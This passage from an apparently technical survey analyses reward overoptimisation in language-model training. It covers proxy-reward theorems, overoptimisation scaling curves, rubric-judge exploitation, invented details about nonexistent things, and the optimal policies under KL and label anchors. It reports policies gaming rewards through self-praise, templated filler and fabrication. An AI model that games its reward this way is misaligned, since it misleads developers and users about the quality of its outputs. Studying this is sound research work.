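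Another of their results concerns proxies that count every attribute but trade them off differently from people. In the budget example, suppose the proxy is 2a + b instead of √a. It rises with b, but its highest score, 20, is still at (10, 0), where true quality is 3.16. The theorem assumes that the set of feasible states is bounded, and it uses the Pareto frontier, the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Some proxy of this kind is guaranteed to drive human value to η or below exactly when a state on the frontier has a value of η or less. In the example, the worst frontier states have a value of 3.16, so counting both attributes at least rules out (0, 0), where the whole budget is wasted.

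Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the two are weighted wrongly, it buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Similarly, adding a readability score to the summariser's ROUGE reward would not protect readability if the score's weight were too low.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the proxy with the narrow spike unnatural. A policy would also have to find the spike, which it may never do if it samples only outputs close to its earlier behaviour.

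### Which qualities compete in language models?

The budget model would be a poor guide to language models if good qualities usually occurred together. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how often they do in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. They counted how often the more helpful response in a pair was rated lower on a second quality. This happened in 2.7% of pairs for correctness, 6.7% for coherence and 77.4% for concision.

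They then trained Llama 2 7B on weighted mixtures of helpfulness and one other quality. Correctness and coherence each improved along with helpfulness at every weight they tried. In their main runs, no weight improved both helpfulness and concision. This suggests that a helpfulness reward is far more likely to harm concision than correctness, although it isn't a direct test of an unmeasured quality because every mixture gave the second quality some weight.

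The results differed on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following conflicted with helpfulness in fewer than 20% of pairs, yet training lowered all three at every weight. Average response length had grown to as much as 970 words, and over 95% of responses repeated a four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new responses from the same models with controls on repetition, average length roughly halved and the scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict between values therefore came from length and repetition.

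Length is the clearest case of a shared budget, because a sentence on one point leaves less room for others. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a language agent learned from pairs of answers in which the shorter one was preferred. Its ability to chain several steps of reasoning fell by nearly a third, because the shorter of two correct answers is usually less thorough. A reward that varied with the type of question improved all four abilities measured, so the conflict came partly from applying one preference for brevity to every question.

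For summarisation, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) plots the trade-offs of overall quality against conciseness and against faithfulness to the article. The paper's training method achieved better combinations of quality and conciseness than the methods it was compared with, so part of what looks like an unavoidable trade-off may come from a weakness in the training method.

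In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of what happens to an unmeasured quality. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Both reward models were trained on the same preference data and were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, and neither checked facts. But the Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, while the Llama one gave higher scores to displays of diligence. The researchers then asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist.

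| Policy | Reward model | Correct answers | No answer | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before reward training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before reward training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The first two percentages are for ordinary questions, and the last is for questions about things that do not exist. Policies trained with the Qwen reward model invented details almost every time. Those trained with the Llama reward model invented far less, but they stopped answering ordinary questions and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward measured truthfulness, and how each one affected it depended on what that reward favoured instead.

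Wang, Du and colleagues also tested sycophancy, defined here as accepting a wrong answer that the user suggests. The reward models scored sycophantic responses about the same as other responses, although two larger reward models, standing in for true quality, scored them clearly lower. After training, the policies' tendency to follow a wrong suggestion was within 9 percentage points of its starting level. As in the example with separate limits, a quality the reward ignored stayed roughly stable when sacrificing it did not increase the reward. However, all these runs used a weak model anchor (β = 0.005), which may also have helped keep sycophancy stable.

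## How does the damage grow as training continues?

Overrated outputs and competition between qualities explain why training on a proxy can do harm, but not when the harm begins or how fast it grows. To measure that, researchers need to know the true quality at many points in a training run, and human ratings are too expensive to collect that often. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters. Researchers still compare later results with the curves from this experiment.

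### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as true quality. They labelled the response with the higher gold score as better in each of 100,000 pairs. They used 90% of the pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The policy had first been trained on human demonstrations, and the main reinforcement learning runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from that starting point.

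Reinforcement learning changes the policy, while best-of-n sampling draws n responses to each prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In experiments with both methods, the average gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

The gold score's smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions, and results for a single question are erratic. For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on gold. With 100 samples, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. With 30,000 samples, it was a description of a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

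### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n they calculated the KL as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This means that d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, so a curve in d is also an approximate curve in training time. The formulas that fitted best were

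$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

R is the average gold score, with the starting policy's score set to zero. The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method. Neither is an anchor strength, although the weight of the model anchor is also written β.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

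$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

$$d^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right),\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*.$$

Suppose α is 1 for both methods, while β is 0.25 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning. These values are illustrative, not fitted.

| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
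|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (d²) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 36 |
| Gold score, best-of-n | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| Gold score, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 0.62 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 147 samples per prompt. It loses a quarter of its gain at about 22,000 samples and all of it at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning peaks at d ≈ 2.72 with a score of 1.36 and loses all of its gain by d ≈ 7.39. If d grows in proportion to training steps, a run that peaks at step 1,000 returns to its starting score by about step 2,700.

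Some features of the curves don't depend on the values of α and β. The whole gain disappears at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e ≈ 2.72 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. At half the peak distance, best-of-n has 75% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning has 85%. Stopping too early therefore loses much less of the gain than continuing far too long.

The two score rows do not show which method is better, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL to make the same progress. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

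Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite. Both formulas describe the gold model's scores, and Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between those scores and what people want.

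### What moves the peak?

Larger proxy reward models delayed the fall and raised the peak. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β decreased smoothly with size. More comparison data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies were hardly better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

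Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the KL divergence is at most K and the proxy comes from M comparisons, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

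where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, applies because a policy close to its starting point can't put much more probability on the best responses. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the others, and the best of N normally distributed values is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the starting policy adds risk without raising the attainable gain.

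To test the formula, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the peak gain closely (R² = 0.992), log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and a straight line in M fitted poorly (0.571). Under either logarithmic fit, returns diminish quickly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million multiplies √(log M) by only 1.41. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they do not show that a full training run follows the same law.

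Collecting fresh comparisons during training may help more than starting with a larger set. Suppose a run covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model. By Gao and colleagues' formula, this adds βd log k to the final gold score. In the example above, splitting the run to d = 6 into two stages would raise the score from 0.62 to 2.70. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues left for later work to check.

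Policy size has a less consistent effect. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same KL. The larger one gained less because it started better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a judge model that repeatedly chose the better of two new stories. With judges that reasoned before judging, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the run, at around step 460. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and an 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

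The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes for stories. It produced Elo ratings, which rank competitors by the results of pairwise contests. In one run, the policy's rating fell from 803 at its peak to 501 at step 460. With an untrained judge of the same size, which had been less accurate on a fixed test set, the policy was rated 542 at that step.

Raychev and colleagues also compared the reasoning judges with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories, but policies trained with them lost an average of 130 Elo points after their peak, compared with 60 for policies trained with the verdict-only judges. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how long a reward stays useful. The size of the difference is uncertain because the gold evaluator was a verdict-only model from the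 same family. A different judge compared the two groups' best outputs and rated those from the verdict-only group higher in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

A model can already be damaged when its gold rating peaks. In one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. The gold evaluator compared two stories at a time for the same prompt, so it did not directly measure variety across prompts.

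### The same pattern with rubrics

In recent work the proxy is often a judge model that checks a response against a rubric. The medical run in *Rubric Dropout* followed the usual pattern. The gold score peaked near step 240 while the proxy score kept rising, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The experiment also covered science questions and two smaller models. The figures below are gold scores in per cent.

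| Policy size | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

A peak is the best of many noisy measurements, so comparing it with a later average somewhat exaggerates the fall. This could explain part of the 3-to-5-point drop on medical questions, but it could hardly explain the 16-to-22-point drop on science. Late in the science run, every response from the 8B model reached the length limit, and they were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

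The gold scores come from another judge model, which is also imperfect. A fixed bias in that judge would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Errors that varied with the policy's style could change the shape, although the template-like responses suggest that quality did fall. The paper's remedy was to leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time. The peaks hardly changed, but the 8B model's fall on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4 with half the criteria left out.

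*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the growth of the damage depends on the judge that supplies the reward. The researchers trained the same policy separately with a weak judge, which agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 83% of criteria, and a strong judge, which agreed on 92%. On HealthBench, a separate test of health answers, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

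At regular intervals, they also measured what share of the policy's newly earned credits all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share grew from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. So under the weak judge, a growing part of each apparent improvement was false. The kinds of mistake barely changed during training. Typically, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit when the response met only one.

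But the strong judge did not prevent all the damage. When other models compared whole responses without a rubric, they chose the original model's over the trained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Overall quality can therefore decline even when the score rises throughout a run.

When the damage starts also depends on the flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known flaw to a judge: a bonus for a feature such as certain words or self-praise. They tried four features on each of two datasets. In six of the eight runs the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478, and in the other two it never did. On one dataset, it began to exploit the bonus for certain words at step 116 and the bonus for self-praise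 at step 478.

The policy tended to start exploiting a flaw sooner if, early in training, the rewarded feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, because training for good answers then made the feature more common too. Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. A few hundred steps without exploitation are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

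### Runs that got worse from the start

The legal model in *Better Call Reward* did not improve at any measured point in training. Its reward counted citations, legal terms and words, but gave no credit for answering the yes-or-no question correctly. The table gives its results at three early checkpoints, with accuracy measured on 84 questions.

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
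|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

On the larger test set, accuracy ended at 0.072, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, mainly because most responses no longer gave an answer. The share with a proper answer line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The reward encouraged longer responses, the instructions put the answer last, and a 256-token limit cut many responses off before they reached it. About 35 responses still had a proper answer line, and 65.7% of those answers were correct. The result comes from a single run, and a higher token limit might have prevented much of the drop in accuracy.

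Accuracy had already dropped by a third while the KL was below 0.01, compared with values of 4 or more in the worked example. Training software often records KL as an average per token. If this figure is such an average, the KL for a whole response of about 140 tokens would be close to 1, still below 4. No KL value is safe for every reward, because a small change in behaviour, such as omitting one line, can ruin an answer.

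In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similarly steady decline in models that answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. As a 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose, a stronger model's ratings of its answers fell steadily, ending 0.98 points below the starting model's on a 10-point scale. A 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.64 points.

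A second reward also checked for keywords from reference answers. With this reward, average quality ended higher than it began at all four model sizes, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, instead of declining. However, at 32 billion parameters, 26.4% of responses were still worse than the starting model's.

### Why the curve has no single shape

A simple best-of-n example can produce all of these patterns. Suppose a model's possible responses are ranked by proxy score and split into the bottom half, the next 49% and the top 1%. The selected response comes from the bottom half only if all n samples do, which has probability 0.5ⁿ. It comes from the top 1% if at least one sample does, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. As n grows, the selection shifts from the bottom group to the middle one and then to the top. The effect on average quality depends on the true quality of each group.

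| True quality (bottom, middle, top) | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 8 | 6.01 | 6.91 | 7.09 | 7.63 | 8.00 |
| 5, 7, 2 | 5.95 | 6.68 | 6.52 | 3.83 | 2.00 |
| 5, 4, 2 | 4.48 | 3.98 | 3.81 | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| 5, 3, 8 | 4.05 | 3.32 | 3.48 | 6.17 | 8.00 |

Quality improves throughout in the first row, rises and then falls in the second, falls from the start in the third, and falls and then recovers in the fourth. Gao and colleagues found the pattern in the second row, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The proxy in that row scores most responses correctly but misjudges a rare group among the highest-scoring ones, so the harm appears only when the search is wide enough to find that group.

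An error in the proxy need not cause quality to fall. Adding a constant to every score, as in Wahi's example, would leave the table unchanged, and independent, normally distributed errors would only shrink the gain. Gao and colleagues calculate that if such errors vary as much as quality does, the expected gain in quality is half the gain in the proxy. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are less reliable. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary responses that longer is better, and continue to give longer responses higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

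*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same four shapes. It also states a theorem that for best-of-n and similar methods, the curve either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, whatever the true reward. The theorem as stated is too broad. It holds if average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, as it does in every row of the table. But if the top 0.01% of responses in the last row had a quality of 2 instead of 8, average quality would fall to about 3.3 at n = 4, recover to 7.4 at n = 1,000 and drop to 2.0 by n = 100,000.

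## What does each kind of anchor do to the trained model?

How far quality can fall depends partly on which policy maximises the objective, because training moves towards that policy. An anchor changes which policy that is. For a single input, we can find this policy exactly with a short calculation, and the result for a model anchor is very different from the result for a label anchor. The formulas below fix one input x and write π(y) for π(y | x).

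### The best policy under a model anchor

With only the model anchor (λ = 0), training on one input maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where the probabilities must sum to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, an extra variable ν that enforces the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

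$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\nu=0.$$

Solving for π(y), and choosing ν so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A smaller β makes the factor grow faster. An output with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

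A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that this is the maximum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves it by rearranging the objective into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. Physicists know π* as a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

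### The best policy under a label anchor

With only the label anchor (β = 0), training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)+\lambda\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y),$$

where p is the label distribution, the probability that a person would write each output. With μ as the multiplier, every output that appears in the labels must satisfy

$$r(y)+\lambda\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}=\mu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{\lambda\,p(y)}{\mu-r(y)}.$$

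Grill and colleagues derived this form in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) while analysing the game-playing program AlphaZero. Zhang and Ba derive it for language models in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026). In general μ has no simple formula, but *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) shows that Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated approximation, reliably finds it.

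Outputs absent from the labels have a p of zero, so the anchor term drops out and only the reward remains. Under the best policy, none of these outputs can have a reward above μ, because shifting probability to such an output would raise the objective. The policy gives no probability to those with a reward below μ, and can give some only to those whose reward equals μ.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate how much probability an unlabelled output gets when its reward, μ, is higher than that of any labelled output. The result depends on the sum of λp(y)/(μ − r(y)) over the labelled outputs. If the sum is at least 1, the labelled outputs get all the probability. If it is less than 1, the unlabelled output gets the remainder.

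Multiplying the condition for μ by π(y) and summing over all outputs shows that the average proxy reward equals μ − λ. Since μ is at least the highest reward, the best policy's average proxy reward is at most λ below it. A small λ therefore forces the average proxy reward close to its maximum, even if the highest-scoring output is worthless.

### Three outputs, one of them an exploit

Suppose a summariser can produce three outputs for an article: a good summary, a mediocre one, and an exploit, which scores highly on the proxy but has no value to a reader. The reference model produces the exploit 1% of the time, and the human writers never do.

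| Output | Proxy reward | True quality | Reference model | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mediocre | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Exploit | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The model anchor's formula gives the following probabilities and averages.

| β | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.487 | 0.636 |
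| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.256 | 0.027 | 0.534 | 0.676 |
| 0.3 | 0.768 | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.564 | 0.688 |
| 0.2 | 0.789 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.605 | 0.677 |
| 0.1 | 0.515 | 0.017 | 0.468 | 0.782 | 0.419 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.016 |

As the anchor weakens, quality first improves, because the good summary gains probability from the mediocre one. It peaks at about β = 0.28 and then collapses as probability shifts to the exploit. Lowering β produces the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured during training, because the exponential reweighting behind the earlier covariance formula passes through exactly these policies, with training time t = 1/β.

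The collapse is sudden because Z cancels when one probability is divided by another. The exploit's probability relative to the good summary's is

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{exploit})}{\pi^*(\text{good})}=\frac{0.01}{0.60}\,e^{(1.0-0.6)/\beta}.$$

The two are equally likely at β = 0.4/ln 60 ≈ 0.098. If the exploit were 100 times rarer in the reference model, the crossing point would fall only to about 0.046, because the formula uses the logarithm of the reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation where the output with the highest reward was rarer than one with a slightly lower reward. The formula predicted a crossing at β ≈ 0.132, and the more likely of the two outputs in the trained policies changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

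Under the label anchor, the same outputs and rewards give a different pattern.

| λ | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.480 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.000 | 0.516 | 0.688 |
| 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.229 | 0.171 | 0.600 | 0.571 |
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.114 | 0.586 | 0.800 | 0.286 |
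| 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.057 | 0.793 | 0.900 | 0.143 |

With μ at the exploit's reward of 1, the probabilities of the labelled outputs sum to λ(0.6/0.4 + 0.4/0.7) ≈ 2.07λ. This sum reaches 1 when λ is about 0.483, and at or above that value the exploit has zero probability. Below it, the exploit has the remaining probability, and true quality falls in direct proportion to λ as λ decreases.

At a weight of 0.2, the model anchor gives the exploit about 10% of the probability and the label anchor gives it 59%. The label anchor would still give it 59% if the labels had exactly the reference model's probabilities, exploit included, so the missing 1% in the labels does not cause the difference. The label anchor is sometimes the stronger one. At a weight of 0.05, the good summary would keep a probability of 0.075 under the label anchor and 0.020 under the model anchor.

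When the anchor is strong, the choice between a label anchor and a model anchor matters little. With a weight of 1 and (0.60, 0.40, 0) as the reference for both, the good summary gets a probability of 0.667 under the label anchor and 0.669 under the model anchor. The results differ much only when the reward is strong enough to move the policy far.

### Which outputs can vanish, and which can spread?

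The conditions for the best policy explain the difference. Under either anchor, every output with some probability must have the same total of reward plus an adjustment. The adjustment is

- λp(y)/π(y) under a label anchor, and
- −β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) under a model anchor.

The label anchor's adjustment to a labelled output grows in proportion to how rare the output has become, so the output can't disappear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every labelled output keeps at least λ/(1 + λ) of its label probability, which is one sixth at λ = 0.2. But an unlabelled output gets no adjustment, so in the formula only competition for probability keeps it from becoming more common.

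Under the model anchor, the adjustment is negative for any output that becomes more likely than it was in the reference model. At β = 0.05, the exploit is 98 times as likely as before, which lowers its total by 0.23. This is too little to cancel its 0.4 lead over the good summary, but at β = 0.5 the same increase would lower its total by 2.3. For outputs that become less likely, the adjustment is positive but grows only logarithmically. At β = 0.05, the mediocre summary is about 12,000 times rarer than before, yet this adds only 0.47 to its total. Losing the mediocre summary does little harm, but a good summary with a modest proxy reward would nearly disappear in the same way.

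A label anchor uses forward KL, which keeps good outputs likely without ruling out others. A model anchor uses reverse KL, which penalises unusual outputs but lets the probability of good ones fall almost to zero.

Experiments disagree on whether forward or reverse KL works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the policy's choices more random than the task required. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked better. Its reference was a rough modification of the current policy, which reverse KL forced the policy to imitate too closely. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have focused too much on reverse KL when trying to stop trained models from losing alternative correct answers.

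Forward KL also has a reputation for keeping a policy within its data. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, used it in robot-control tasks to prevent actions unlike the recorded ones, and report that it did this better than reverse KL. This seems to contradict the three-output example, but in that example the policy searches for outputs with high rewards and finds the exploit. Shan, Fan and colleagues learned preferences only from recorded pairs of behaviour, so their training did not search for new actions with high rewards.

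Zhang and Ba give another explanation for why a forward KL anchor favours the top score. For any reward, they derive a transformed reward whose best policy under reverse KL matches the original reward's best policy under forward KL. The transformation keeps the rewards in the same order but widens the gaps between the highest ones. With the reference model's probabilities and a weight of 0.2, the exploit's lead over the good summary grows from 0.4 to 0.96, while the good summary's lead over the mediocre one shrinks from 0.3 to 0.11.

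They also list the best policies for other penalties, including Pearson's χ² divergence, which squares the relative change in each probability. Under this penalty, an output's probability rises only linearly with its reward, until the lowest-scoring outputs reach zero. In the example, a χ² penalty with a weight of 0.05 gives a true quality of 0.755, higher than either KL anchor achieves at any weight. For small changes, that weight is equivalent to a reverse KL weight of 0.1, which gives 0.419. But the model then never produces the mediocre summary, and the penalty would hold back a rare but excellent summary as firmly as it holds back the exploit.

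None of these penalties depends on true quality. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, that if two images are equally likely under the reference model, training favours whichever has the higher proxy reward. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, the worse image becomes more likely than the better one at every β. They therefore applied the penalty only to samples whose rewards were suspiciously high compared with those from other reward models. Penalising about 10% of samples was enough to prevent the damage in their tests.

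### Why "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" can mislead

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the common textbook descriptions of reverse KL as mode-seeking (it fits one peak of a distribution and ignores the rest) and forward KL as mass-covering do not carry over simply to anchors. These descriptions apply when a restricted model, such as a single bell curve, has to approximate a target with several peaks. A flexible model can match the whole target under either KL. With an anchor, the more important question is what target the reward and the anchor together define.

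For example, suppose two good summaries have the same proxy reward, but one is ten times as likely under the reference model. The exponential factors cancel, so it stays ten times as likely at every β. The same holds for a label anchor, so neither direction of KL makes the two summaries equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rarer summary's reward. At β = 0.2, adding 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46 would make the two equally likely.

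Whether forward or reverse KL preserves more of an old task can also depend on the shape of the policy. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy that had to learn a new task without losing an old one. They fitted the new target either by forward KL, as training on labels does, or by reverse KL, as anchored reward training does. When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL preserved more of the old task. By the time the policy had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new target, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had two peaks, it lost 0.12 under forward KL and almost nothing under reverse KL.

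Training software may not apply the KL named in its documentation. The code usually estimates the penalty from sampled tokens. GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each output relative to others for the same prompt, uses an estimator whose average value is the reverse KL. But Zhang and Ba explain that its gradient is that of the forward KL, and training follows the gradient. If the three outputs in the example were single tokens, this change from reverse to forward KL would raise the exploit's probability from 0.097 to 0.592 at a weight of 0.2. A simpler estimator is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If the code differentiates this estimator directly, its average gradient is zero, so it doesn't anchor the policy. It works as intended when the code subtracts it from the reward.

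### Doubling the reward halves the anchor

Multiplying both the reward and the anchor's weight by the same positive number multiplies the whole objective by that number, so the best policy stays the same. Only their ratio matters. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/2)}.$$

In the example, doubling the rewards while keeping β at 0.2 gives the same results as the β = 0.1 row, and true quality falls from 0.677 to 0.419. The label anchor behaves the same way. At λ = 0.4, doubling the rewards cuts true quality from 0.571 to 0.286.

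A value of β or λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reward's range. Writing ROUGE as 39 instead of 0.39 would weaken the anchor by a factor of 100. At β = 0.001, the value used to train R1-Zero, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the relative probability of two outputs by e^100, or more than 10^43.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use the equivalence to analyse a different training goal, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They show that the best policy for this goal is the ordinary one with a separate anchor strength for each prompt:

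$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}},$$

where p* is the best policy's chance of success on a single attempt. With k = 4, a prompt with p* = 0.9 has an anchor 250 times as strong as β, while a prompt with p* = 0.1 has one about a third as strong. Training could achieve the same result by leaving β alone and rescaling the reward for each prompt.

Some algorithms routinely rescale rewards. GRPO divides them by their standard deviation σ across the answers to a prompt. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that this acts like an anchor of strength βσ. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, σ is 0.5 when half the answers are correct but only about 0.1 when 99% are. The anchor is therefore about five times weaker on the easier prompt, whereas the goal that Matrenok and colleagues analyse would make it stronger. As the policy settles on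 one answer, σ shrinks and the anchor weakens further.

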